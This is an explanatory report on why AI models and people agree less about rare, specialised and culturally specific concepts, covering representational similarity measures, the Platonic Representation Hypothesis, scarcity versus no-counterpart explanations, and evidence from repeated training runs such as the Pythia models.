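# Weaker Agreement Between AI Models and People on Rare, Specialised and Culturally Specific Concepts

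## What it means for models and people to share a concept

Concept convergence is the tendency of separately trained AI models, or of models and people, to organise concepts in similar ways. According to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), researchers began measuring it in the mid-2010s, first in computer vision, and found that different models often represent the same things in similar but far from identical ways. Much of the evidence since then comes from ordinary material, such as photographs of common scenes and picture captions from Wikipedia. Unusual concepts are a harder test, partly because it is less clear what would count as agreement about them.

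In a language model, a familiar word such as "dog" lies close to "pet", "bark" and "furry" and far from "molasses". Model–model agreement about dogs means that two models both have roughly this arrangement. Model–human agreement means that the words closest to "dog" in a model are also the ones people judge most similar to it. Either kind of agreement can exist without the other. For example, two models may match each other closely but both differ from people.

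The verb *plʔeŋ* comes from Jahai, the language of some 1,000 foragers in the rainforest of the Malay Peninsula (*Do Humans Really Prefer Semi-open Natural Landscapes?*). Majid and Burenhult (2014), in *Odors are expressible in language*, translate it as having a bloody smell that attracts tigers, and give squirrel blood and crushed head lice as examples. A model that agreed with Jahai speakers would place these two close together and apart from rotten meat, faeces and prawn paste, which Jahai speakers describe with a different verb, one for stinking.

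Linguists call it a lexical gap when one language has a word for a concept and another does not. English speakers mostly describe a smell by its source, as in "like a banana", whereas Jahai has about a dozen verbs for qualities of smell. In *Olfactory language and abstraction across cultures*, Majid, Burenhult and colleagues (2018) asked 30 Jahai speakers and 30 Dutch speakers to name the same 37 odorants. The Jahai speakers gave 22 distinct answers between them and took about two seconds to reply, while the Dutch speakers gave 707 and took about thirteen. Yet the two groups' first facial reactions showed much the same pleasure or disgust, so they seem to differ in how they categorise smells rather than in how they perceive them.

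### Representations and closeness

A neural network represents a word or a picture as the list of activation values that the input produces, usually in a single layer. Researchers treat this list as a vector, an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and often call it an embedding. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) gives the example of "cat", whose vector points in nearly the same direction as the one for "kitten" and in a very different direction from the one for "truck". A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

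The direction that represents a concept in one model can't be compared directly with the direction that represents it in another. If engineers train the same system twice on the same data, "cat" ends up pointing in a different direction each time, because each run starts from different random values. The relations between concepts can carry over, such as whether "cat" is closer to "kitten" than to "truck", and by how much. So researchers compare the distances between concepts inside one model with the distances inside another. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described this to Quanta Magazine as measuring "the similarity of similarities".

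### Three measures of agreement

*Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed the method of that name in neuroscience, as a way to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computational models. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) set out the procedure in *Representational geometry*. The researcher records the pattern of activity that each item produces, makes a table of how much the patterns differ for each pair of items, and then correlates that table with one from another system. Because the comparison uses only the tables, the researcher doesn't have to work out which neuron in a brain corresponds to which unit in a model. A table can also come from behaviour, such as people's similarity ratings or the items they confuse with one another, so the method is well suited to measuring agreement between models and people.

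Nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on what lies close by. For an item *i*, let N_A(*i*) be the *k* items nearest to it in model A, and N_B(*i*) the *k* items nearest to it in model B. Then

overlap(*i*) = |N_A(*i*) ∩ N_B(*i*)| / *k*

which is the share of the item's *k* closest items that the two models have in common. The score for a whole set of items is the mean over all of them. Order within the lists does not count.

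An invented example with six words and *k* = 2 shows how it works. One word is "civet", a small cat-like mammal. Perfumers once used the scent from its glands, and an expensive coffee is named after it. Suppose model A learned mostly from natural history and model B mostly from shopping pages.

| Word | Two nearest in model A | Two nearest in model B | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | cat, wolf | cat, wolf | 1 |
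| cat | dog, civet | dog, wolf | 0.5 |
| wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
| civet | cat, dog | perfume, coffee | 0 |
| perfume | coffee, civet | civet, coffee | 1 |
| coffee | perfume, civet | perfume, civet | 1 |

The mean is 4.5 divided by 6, or 0.75, which looks like good agreement even though the models share no neighbours for the one rare word. "Perfume" and "coffee" score 1 partly because a list of six words leaves few other neighbours to choose from. Even by chance, two random picks of two words out of five would overlap by 0.4 on average. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) note in *Back into Plato's Cave* that with larger sets the chance level shrinks to about *k*/*n* for *k* neighbours among *n* items. For ten neighbours among 1,024 items, that is just under 0.01.

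Measuring agreement over all pairs of items rather than only near neighbours can change the result. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) first tried a measure that covers every pair, as representational similarity analysis does, and found only a very weak trend towards agreement. They then switched to nearest neighbours, reasoning that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be critical.

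Divergence between predicted word distributions leaves representations aside and concerns what language models predict. Given the start of a sentence, a language model assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compare two such sets of probabilities, *p* and *q*, by their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

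KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*w*) · log [*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)]

where the sum runs over every possible next word *w*. The result is zero when the two models predict identically. If *p* splits its probability evenly between two words and *q* gives them 0.75 and 0.25, the divergence is about 0.14 (with natural logarithms); if *q* gives them 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 0.51. Fehlauer and colleagues average this over many contexts and many pairs of models.

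A simpler option would be to correlate the two models' surprisals. A model's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. Fehlauer and colleagues avoid this because two models can have almost perfectly correlated surprisals while one is far more confident than the other. However, their own measure requires models with the same vocabulary of words and word fragments, so it suits repeated runs of one design better than models from different companies.

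### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", by Huh and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made convergence a prominent topic. Its central claim is that neural networks with different training objectives, different data and different kinds of input are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The title refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Here the shadows are pictures and sentences, and the things outside are the world that produced them. Huh and colleagues presented the work as a position paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, and it is best read as an argument with supporting experiments.

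One of those experiments compared 78 vision models by nearest-neighbour overlap, with *k* = 10, on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks had more similar representations. Another experiment compared vision models given images from Wikipedia with language models given the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched the vision model's neighbours among the images.

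Huh and colleagues offer three reasons why this might happen. Few representations can serve many tasks at once, so training on more tasks narrows the choice; larger models are more likely to reach the best solution if there is one; and neural networks have a bias towards simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument about an idealised world. In it, a certain family of learning methods ends with a representation in which the similarity of two observations equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

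PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) · P(*b*))]

Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how much more often *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance. If red things and round things occur together in the world, they also occur together in photographs and in sentences, so a learner given either should arrive at the same similarities. This assumes that the learner has enough data and that each photograph or sentence preserves everything about the event behind it.

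Huh and colleagues concede that real data do not meet the second condition. Language may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and no picture easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". When two inputs carry different information, they expect agreement to rise only as far as the shared information allows. In a preliminary test, longer and more detailed captions did bring language models closer to vision models. They also note that robotics has not shown the same convergence, that systems built for one narrow purpose may never show it, and that developers who try to imitate human reasoning may be producing some of the similarity themselves. The agreement between pictures and captions reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and they leave open whether the rest is noise or major differences. Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*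 (2026), and Koepke and colleagues have since disputed how much the measured convergence shows.

For unusual concepts, the most relevant doubt is about the choice of test items. Christopher Wolfram, who studies representational similarity at the University of Chicago, told Quanta Magazine, "Who knows what would happen if you did some weirder dataset?" Phillip Isola, the senior author of the hypothesis, replied in the same article that science looks for universals, and that cases of convergence explain more than cases without it. That approach is reasonable for finding a general law, but a score on Wikipedia captions provides little evidence about whether a model has the right idea of squirrel blood.

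### The long tail and four kinds of unusual concept

Weird items are not scarce. Word frequencies in a long text roughly follow Zipf's law, which Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf's law*, writes as

frequency = *C* / rank

where *C* is a constant for the text. The second most common word occurs half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on down. Suppose a text of one million words, 60,000 of them different, followed this formula exactly. The hundred commonest words would then make up about 45 per cent of the text, while more than 51,000 of the 60,000 would occur fewer than ten times each. Those 51,000 are the long tail: very many words, each of which occurs seldom.

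Real texts only approximate the formula. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws* reports a steeper fall in frequency among very rare words. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) fitted three versions of the law to more than 30,000 English texts, and one version fitted over 40 per cent of them across the whole range of frequencies. The argument here depends only on the lopsided shape. In the imaginary text above, the 51,000 rare words account for only about a sixth of the running words, so an average over running text mostly reflects common words, while an average over the dictionary mostly reflects rare ones. The same two models could therefore score well on one average and badly on the other.

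Rarity in text is only one way a concept can be unusual, and it is easily confused with three others. The word "civet" is rare in English text, but English speakers who know it use it for much the same animal.

Specialised fields often use common words with rare meanings, so a count of word frequencies would not reveal the problem. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "motion". An Aristotelian physicist uses the word to explain changes in quality, while a Newtonian uses it to describe the mechanics of projectiles, and the two could hardly have a useful conversation about it.

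Low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on, raise a separate issue, because text is scarce even for concepts as ordinary as rain. A culturally specific distinction is one that some communities draw and others do not, and it can occur in a language with any amount of text. Russian, for instance, has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue.

*Plʔeŋ* belongs to both of the last two groups, but it is not rare to Jahai speakers. Majid and colleagues report that the Jahai smell verbs appear in everyday conversation and in children's speech. Majid and Burenhult add that many of the rodents and civets that the Jahai forage are *plʔeŋ*, and that people consider them dangerous for that reason. On English web pages, the word's frequency would be at or near zero. How rare a concept seems depends on which body of text is counted, and a concept that is rare in English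 text may be part of daily life elsewhere.

### From shared concepts to shared relevance judgements

Rane and colleagues warn that matching geometry, such as similar neighbours, does not establish that a model uses a concept as people do. They cite an image classifier that had learned to label pictures "wolf" because of snow in the background. Its answers would look right on ordinary photographs, and the mistake would show only with a wolf on grass or a husky in snow. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related philosophical objection, that measures of matching geometry cannot settle what a representation is about.

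Two parties who share a concept can still differ in their relevance judgements, which are decisions about which features of a situation matter to what should be done. Another Jahai verb, *pʔus*, means roughly "to be musty". According to Majid and Burenhult, nobody minds that mushrooms and deadwood are *pʔus*, but people wouldn't eat cooked food that was. A model could sort every musty thing correctly and still not treat the smell as a reason to avoid the food.

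Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) formalise this gap in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They use the term "construal" for the simplified picture of a situation that a person acts on, and they distinguish understanding a concept from including it in the current construal. Someone may know what a bike lane is and still stand in one because the lane isn't part of their picture of the street just then. An observer who overlooks this may conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

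Their main example is Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She goes to the restaurant because the bakery is in a courtyard she can reach only through a building that she doesn't realise is unlocked. The researchers turned this into simple mazes and ran two algorithms that inferred a walker's preferences from the route. The algorithm that assumed the walker knew every passage confidently made the wrong inference, that she preferred the restaurant. The one that also estimated what she had noticed inferred her preference correctly, and its inferences were closer to those of 100 human participants who watched the same routes.

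Sharing a concept is therefore necessary for sharing a judgement about its relevance, but it is not sufficient. Someone who does not distinguish *plʔeŋ* from other unpleasant smells cannot take that smell into account. They might still act as a Jahai forager would towards every animal on a list of dangerous animals, but the two would act differently when they met an animal that had the smell and was not on the list.

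## Two reasons to expect weaker agreement on unusual concepts

A model may fail to tell *plʔeŋ* apart from other bad smells because the word appears too rarely in its training data for it to learn the meaning. This is the scarcity explanation for weak agreement on unusual concepts. The no-counterpart explanation is that one language or culture draws distinctions that another lacks. A model that learned its concepts from English text may fail on *plʔeŋ* because English has no matching category. Both explanations can apply to the same word, but only a shortage of examples should disappear by itself as training sets grow.

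### Few occurrences give few updates

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, many billions of times. After each batch of predictions, a training algorithm adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce the errors. A rare word produces few errors to correct, so the model gets little practice with it.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, work through a simplified case in which the model has one number to learn for each word. Under plain gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, the error that remains after *t* steps is

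remaining error = (1 − *απ*)ᵗ × starting error

where *π* is the word's share of the text and *α* is the size of the steps. Take *α* = 10. For a word that makes up 5 per cent of the text, the error halves at every step, and after ten steps only a thousandth of it remains. For a word a thousand times rarer, 99.5 per cent of the error remains after ten steps and 61 per cent after a thousand. Much larger steps would not help, because they would make learning unstable for the common words.

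Kunstner and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on Wikipedia text. The model made little or no progress on the rarest words when trained with plain gradient descent. However, developers normally train language models with Adam, an algorithm that rescales each adjustment to the model so that its size depends much less on how common the word is. With Adam, the model improved on rare and common words alike.

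Adam does not remove the problem altogether. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it to train language models on up to 300 billion tokens (words and word fragments), and the models still learned less frequent tokens later. A model's error on a particular token in a particular sentence typically stayed flat, dropped sharply and then stayed flat again. In the examples the researchers compared across three runs with different random seeds, the drop came at about the same point in training each time. Two models that stop training at the same stage may therefore have many of the same gaps.

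### Few occurrences give noisy estimates

If "civet" occurs five times in a corpus and three of those are in articles about perfume, a model will learn a lopsided concept of it however efficient the training algorithm is, because more training on the same five sentences can't supply information they lack.

*Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Handan-Nader et al., 2024) estimates this uncertainty for GloVe, an older method that gives each word a single vector based on which words occur near it. In a collection of twentieth-century American texts, the estimated variance of a word's vector fell smoothly as the word became more frequent. The positions of "she" and "large" were fairly certain, while those of "rigs" and "illumination" were less so. The estimate works only for words that occur near more different words than the vector has dimensions (300 here), so it leaves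 out very rare words, for which the uncertainty is probably greatest.

An invented calculation shows what noise of this kind would do to agreement. Take a set of word pairs, all equally rare, and suppose that each pair has a true similarity, meaning the value that competent speakers would settle on. Each model's estimate is the true value plus random noise, and the noise shrinks as the number of occurrences, *n*, grows. Write σ² for the variance of the true values across the pairs and *s*²/*n* for the variance of the noise. If the noise in two models is independent, their estimates correlate at

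*r* = σ² / (σ² + *s*²/*n*) = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*)

where *c* = *s*²/σ² is the noise from a single occurrence relative to the real differences between pairs. Each model's correlation with the true values is the square root of *r*. It is higher than *r* because the true values contain no noise of their own.

Now let both models learn from one corpus, and suppose that they pick up exactly the same noise from it. Their estimates are then identical and correlate perfectly, but neither model is any closer to the truth. With *c* = 20, the results are:

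| Occurrences (*n*) | Two models with independent noise | Two models with the same noise | Either model with the true values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.995 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.30 |

At 20 occurrences, the models could correlate with each other at 0.50 or perfectly, depending only on where their data came from, but each would correlate with people at 0.71 either way. If the models shared four-fifths of the noise variance, they would correlate with each other at 0.90. Someone who looked only at that figure would greatly overestimate how well either model matched people.

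Real models probably fall between the two extremes, since developers collect much of the same web. A few pages may supply most occurrences of a rare word, and any mistakes on those pages would then pass into every model. Ramidi and Scharp worry more broadly that a structure common to many models might reflect the conditions of human life on Earth, where all the available data come from, rather than anything universal about meaning. Scarcity is therefore a better reason to expect weak agreement between models and people than weak agreement among models.

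The shape of the curve is more trustworthy than the numbers. The calculation does not account for differences in how informative real occurrences are, or for people's disagreement with one another about rare words, and nobody has measured *c* for a modern language model in this way.

### Concepts without a counterpart

The noise calculation assumes that all models are estimating the same true value. That assumption fails if two groups of people organise the concept differently.

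The simplest cases are lexical gaps. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, count a concept as a gap even if the other language can express it in a phrase. Japanese *komorebi*, for instance, means sunlight filtering through trees. English speakers understand that phrase at once, so a missing word need not mean a missing idea. But gaps cause trouble for any method that compares languages word by word. Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, show how vocabularies can fail to line up with the example of Spanish *dedo*, which covers both fingers and toes. More Spanish text would fix the position of *dedo* more exactly, but Spanish would still have one word where English has two. Vulić and colleagues regard such cases as relatively rare.

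Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, argue that the more serious mismatches lie in how people use an expression, which a single vector per word can't capture. They object to the assumption that every concept in one language has an equivalent in every other, and that meaning survives translation into another language and back. They propose treating a concept as a usage cloud. A researcher gathers many sentences that contain the expression, all from one language and one period, and runs them through a multilingual encoder, a model that turns text in several languages into vectors. Each occurrence of the expression becomes one point in the cloud.

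Their main example is the Mandarin expression *xīnkǔ le*, roughly "you've worked hard". Superiors may say it to subordinates, colleagues may say it to one another, and people also use it in service encounters and ironically. Hsieh and Lian treat these uses as four regions of one cloud, and the cloud for English "good job" has no matching regions.

Translation then becomes a map, *τ*, from one cloud to the other, and Hsieh and Lian set two conditions for a good one. A map is lexically faithful if it carries the centre of the source cloud, *μ*_A, to within a small distance *ε* of the centre of the target cloud, *μ*_B:

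‖*τ*(*μ*_A) − *μ*_B‖ < *ε*

A map is structurally faithful if each use keeps roughly the same neighbours in the same order. The researcher ranks each point's neighbours before and after the mapping, and the average change in rank must be smaller than a second tolerance, *δ*. A translator who rendered every *xīnkǔ le* as "good job" might satisfy the condition on centres, but the four uses would land in one place and the order of neighbours would be lost. Hsieh and Lian argue that standard translation tests miss this failure because they score each sentence against only one or a few reference translations.

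A pair of concepts is unalignable if no map can meet both conditions at once. In symbols, with *v*₁ for how far a map misses on centres and *v*₂ for how far it misses on neighbours, the pair is unalignable when

inf over all *τ* of max { *v*₁(*τ*)/*ε*, *v*₂(*τ*)/*δ* } > 1

The "max" gives each map a score equal to the larger of its two errors, measured in units of the tolerance, and the "inf" is the lowest score that any map can approach. Suppose one map puts the centre well within tolerance but scrambles the neighbours by three times the permitted amount, so it scores 3. Another keeps the neighbours in order but misses the centre by twice the permitted distance, so it scores 2. If no other map can bring the score down to 1, the pair is unalignable.

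Hsieh and Lian describe three causes of this result, and more than one may apply to the same concept. One is pragmatic-load asymmetry, in which the source language marks a social or grammatical distinction that the target language does not. Examples include *xīnkǔ le*, honorifics, and evidentials, which are grammatical forms that show how a speaker knows something.

Diachronic non-stationarity means that a concept has changed over time, so no single translation fits all its periods. For example, the Mandarin word *qíng* now means feeling or affection, but in classical texts it mainly referred to the facts of a situation. Language models learn mostly from recent web text, so they will tend to read the modern sense into old writing.

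Hsieh and Lian call the remaining route categorial non-correspondence. The two languages divide up the whole area differently, and the target cloud resembles a flattened projection of the source cloud. They give no example, though *dedo* may be close to one.

The definition specifies precisely what a mismatch would be, but it is less useful for finding out whether one exists. The result depends on the tolerances, since almost any pair will align if they are generous and almost none will if they are very strict. Hsieh and Lian illustrate the *xīnkǔ le* case with synthetic clouds and describe *qíng* as a test worth running. Each cloud also depends on the encoder that produced it, so two encoders may disagree about the same pair. Hsieh and Lian consider this an advantage because they want to diagnose particular encoders.

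Dependence on the encoder makes it harder to tell whether an expression aligns poorly because training data is scarce or because it has no counterpart in the other language. An encoder trained on little Mandarin might scatter the uses of *xīnkǔ le* at random, making a translatable expression look unalignable. It might also fail to distinguish the four uses, so that the Mandarin cloud looks as plain as the English one and the expression seems to translate perfectly. Hsieh and Lian doubt that more data alone would fix the problem, but this is a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their evidence does not rule out the possibility that it would.

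### The case that scale closes the gap

There is good reason to think that rare concepts are easier to learn than a count of occurrences suggests, because a model can often build a rare word from parts it has learned. FastText, the method that Vulić and colleagues used, forms a word's vector from its strings of three to six letters. A reader who had never seen "civetlike" could work it out from "civet" and "like", and fastText can do something similar. Word parts don't always help, though. "Civet" shares the string "vet" with "velvet" and "veteran", which are unrelated in meaning, and *plʔeŋ* has no parts that an English-trained model would have learned.

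Models can also learn from related patterns when direct examples are missing. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, tested this with the construction in "a beautiful five days", where "a" unusually precedes a plural noun. They trained small models on 100 million words of English and tested whether they scored a correct example higher than each of four corrupted versions, such as "beautiful five days". The models succeeded about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing, although the construction appeared in only 0.02 per cent of the utterances in the training text. Misra and Mahowald then removed all 2,448 instances they could detect and trained new models, which still succeeded 47 per cent of the time.

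The models seem to have generalised from more common patterns, such as "a few days is all we need", which also treats several days as a single thing. When Misra and Mahowald removed related patterns like this as well, new examples of the construction became 36.5 per cent less likely on average. They also found that models generalised better from varied examples than from repetitive ones, so occurrences don't all count equally, although the noise calculation assumed they did. The study is strong evidence that a model can learn something without direct examples, but it concerns grammar, where a rare pattern often has common relatives. A model that filled in "civet" from "cat" would get some things right and others wrong, because the two animals are only partly alike.

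More data could also strengthen agreement. In the noise calculation, raising agreement from 0.50 to 0.90 takes nine times as many occurrences, 180 instead of 20, and training sets have grown by far more than ninefold. Huh and colleagues argue that more data, like more tasks, reduce the number of representations that fit, so a model that had to fit the whole internet and every scientific measurement would have very few to choose from. They also expect images to improve language models and text to improve vision models. Photographs of civets could therefore make up for a shortage of sentences about them.

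This argument works well for any given rare word, but less well for rare words as a group, because a larger corpus makes some rare words common but also brings in new rare ones. The limit Huh and colleagues describe on agreement between different kinds of input also applies, since a photograph of a civet does not show its smell.

Even perfect prediction would not guarantee shared concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains the connection between the observations by a hidden variable of their own. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her variable, Λ, is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses. They prove that hers must meet two conditions:

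mediation: P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) · P(*X*₂ | Λ)

redundancy: Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

Mediation means that once Alice knows Λ, neither observation gives her more information about the other. Redundancy means that she could work out Λ from either observation alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Alice can work it out from any large region, and given the temperature, the details of separate regions are unrelated. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his variable, and Alice's variable is then a function of his only if each observation alone determines it.

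A concept that leaves clear traces everywhere, as temperature does, is therefore safe to translate, but a social distinction that shows only in who is speaking to whom may not be. The theorem only gives conditions that guarantee translation, so a concept that fails them may still translate well in practice. Wentworth and Lorell think that convergence is common among people and among neural networks. Their result also assumes that two models make identical predictions, which is least likely for material that is rare in both models' training data.

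### What each explanation predicts when data are added

If scarcity is the whole problem, agreement with people should rise with the number of relevant occurrences until it reaches the human agreement ceiling, which is how well people agree with one another. Common words should reach it first. Vulić and colleagues found a similar pattern when they matched English vectors from small samples of Wikipedia with English vectors from all of it, so differences between languages could not affect the result. Every frequent word was matched correctly once the sample reached a million sentences, whereas infrequent words needed five million.

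A larger training set may not contain more mentions of an unusual concept. A model could be trained on ten times as much English text with no additional uses of *plʔeŋ*, so its failure to improve would not be evidence against scarcity as an explanation for weaker agreement.

If a concept has no counterpart in the other language, agreement across the two languages should level off below what ordinary concepts reach, however much text developers add in both. Agreement might even fall for a time as an encoder began to separate uses it had previously treated as the same. This limit applies only between languages. A model with ample Jahai text could in principle match Jahai speakers on *plʔeŋ* as closely as they match one another, even though English has no single word for it. Two models with similar training might also agree completely with each other despite the missing counterpart, because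 both reduce *xīnkǔ le* to "good job".

The two explanations are hardest to tell apart where data are scarce. Another invented calculation compares two words. The first has *c* = 47, and only scarcity lowers its agreement. The second has *c* = 20, and its agreement can never exceed 0.6 because part of its meaning has no counterpart.

| Occurrences (*n*) | Scarcity alone | Scarcity and a limit of 0.6 |
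| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

No realistic experiment could distinguish the two words with 20 or fewer occurrences. The difference is obvious by 200, but many words in low-resource languages have fewer than 200 occurrences available. Researchers can get around this by using only part of the text available in a well-documented language, as Vulić and colleagues did with Spanish. This creates scarcity without changing the concepts. They can also look for lexical gaps between two languages with plenty of text, as Jung and colleagues did with Korean and English, because scarcity is then a less likely cause of any mismatch.

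## Evidence from training the same model several times

Two language models may differ on a concept such as "civet" because of their designs, their training data or chance. To isolate the effect of chance, researchers train one design several times on the same text and change only the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices.

The random seed usually controls the starting values of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and the order in which the model reads the training text. Varying either is enough to make runs differ. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs of a 300-million-parameter model under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final error was 0.0082 when both the starting values and the order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting values varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied.

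Those spreads are small, but two models with nearly equal error can still behave differently. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random input to untrained copies of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model. Each copy predicted one particular token far more often than chance, and that token changed with the seed. Enough of these biases remained after training to tell apart models that differed only in their starting values. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that generated text can also be traced to the model that produced it, even when the models differ only in their seeds.

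Models trained on the same text share its gaps and chance patterns. In the extreme case of the noise calculation, this sharing made two models agree perfectly, however rare the word. Experiments that train the same model with different random seeds show how far real training departs from that extreme, but not whether the models agree with people.

### Early findings on word vectors

Researchers studied this kind of instability before today's large language models existed, in methods such as GloVe and word2vec, which give each word a single vector. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, measured it by counting how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours two training runs share. They trained word2vec three times on arts articles from the New York Times, where "international" occurs 106 times. On average, two runs shared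 only four of that word's ten nearest neighbours. One run placed it near "folk" and "chairwoman", and another placed it near "ballet" and "chicago".

In a second collection of English text, rare words had low overlap between runs and common words had high overlap, while words of medium frequency varied widely. Yet Wendlandt and colleagues concluded that frequency is not a major factor. Their regression, which predicted a word's overlap from many properties at once, explained 30 per cent of the variation with or without frequency. Frequency alone explained less than 1 per cent. A word's part of speech and how early it first appeared in the training text were better predictors.

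These results conflict less than they seem to. The regression covered only the 2,521 words that appeared in all seven of the researchers' collections, so it left out most rare words. It also included comparisons between different algorithms and texts, and those larger differences could easily have hidden an effect of frequency.

Specialised vocabulary produced a stronger counterexample. In *Understanding the Stability of Medical Concept Embeddings*, Lee and Sun (2019) trained word2vec three times on about 350,000 medical abstracts and scored each term's stability by how many of its ten nearest neighbours all three runs shared. "Anaesthesia procedure" occurred 10,377 times and "knee joint operation" only 32 times, but both scored 0.8. More than half of the terms with fewer than 100 occurrences scored above 0.5, and the correlation between frequency and stability across all terms was only about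 0.2.

Lee and Sun suggest that the consistency of a term's context also matters. When a word always appears near the same few words, each example moves its vector in the same direction, so a handful of examples may be enough. This is encouraging for technical terms with one narrow use, but less so for words like "motion", which have both a specialised and an ordinary meaning.

By 2021, findings on how word frequency affects stability were mixed. Borah, Barman and Awekar (2021), in *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?*, list one earlier study in which words of medium frequency were the least stable and another in which they were the most stable. In their own tests, on four collections of 41 to 49 million words each, overlap tended to rise with frequency, but every frequency group contained both stable and unstable words. FastText, which uses word parts, was by far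 the most stable method. Its overlap stayed at around 90 per cent, while word2vec and GloVe remained below 60 per cent even after 30 passes through the text.

The early work therefore supports a modest version of the scarcity explanation. Rare words are less stable on average, but frequency is a poor predictor of an individual word's stability.

### Four phases of agreement in the Pythia models

Researchers can compare the predictions of modern language models directly. Pythia is a family of English language models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. The original family had one training run of each size, and *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

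Fehlauer and colleagues took five of the ten runs at each size and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities of every pair at 4,662 places in text that the models had not trained on. They repeated this for copies saved between step 0 and step 128,000, where each step covers about two million tokens, and found that agreement went through four phases.

| Training steps | Agreement between runs | What the models are doing |
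| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Giving every token almost the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Learning how common each token is, regardless of context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Starting to use context |
| 2,000 onwards | Rises slowly, except in the smallest models | Making better use of text from further back |

The fall in the third phase is surprising because the models' predictions kept improving. An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose four words could come next and the right one is "civet". At the start, two models give each word a probability of 0.25, so the divergence between them is zero. Later, both give "civet" 0.4, but one gives "cat" 0.4 and the other gives "coffee" 0.4, with 0.1 for each remaining word. Both models have improved, but the divergence has risen to about 0.42.

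In the last phase of training, runs of the larger models converged again faster, while runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size before it learns stable predictions. Their result for the largest size, 410 million parameters, probably looks worse than it should because it includes an outlier. Van der Wal and colleagues identified two of the ten runs at that size as outliers whose error had spiked during training, and one of these was among the five compared, where it affects four of the ten pairs.

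Fehlauer and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they tested whether models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. They also found the third and fourth phases in repeated training runs of BERT, an older kind of model that fills in missing words. They could not check for the first two phases because no copies of those models exist from the earliest part of training.

The main result for this report is that the runs stayed close together through the third phase when the word that actually came next was common, but moved sharply apart when it was rare, finishing further apart than they had started. The runs also diverged more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on function words such as "the" and "of". Because function words are mostly common, the researchers fitted a regression to separate the effect of frequency from that of word type. Frequency had an independent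 effect from about step 256 onwards, with a coefficient of about 0.05 per unit of log frequency. If the logarithm is natural, a thousandfold difference in frequency corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 in divergence, which is large compared with the divergence of about 0.41 for their examples of middling tokens.

The runs learned about rare tokens even though they finished further apart on them than they started. Each run's error on these tokens fell almost continuously during training, but the runs filled in what remained uncertain in different ways. At step 0 they agreed because none of them had learned anything, so their initial agreement is a poor standard for judging the later results.

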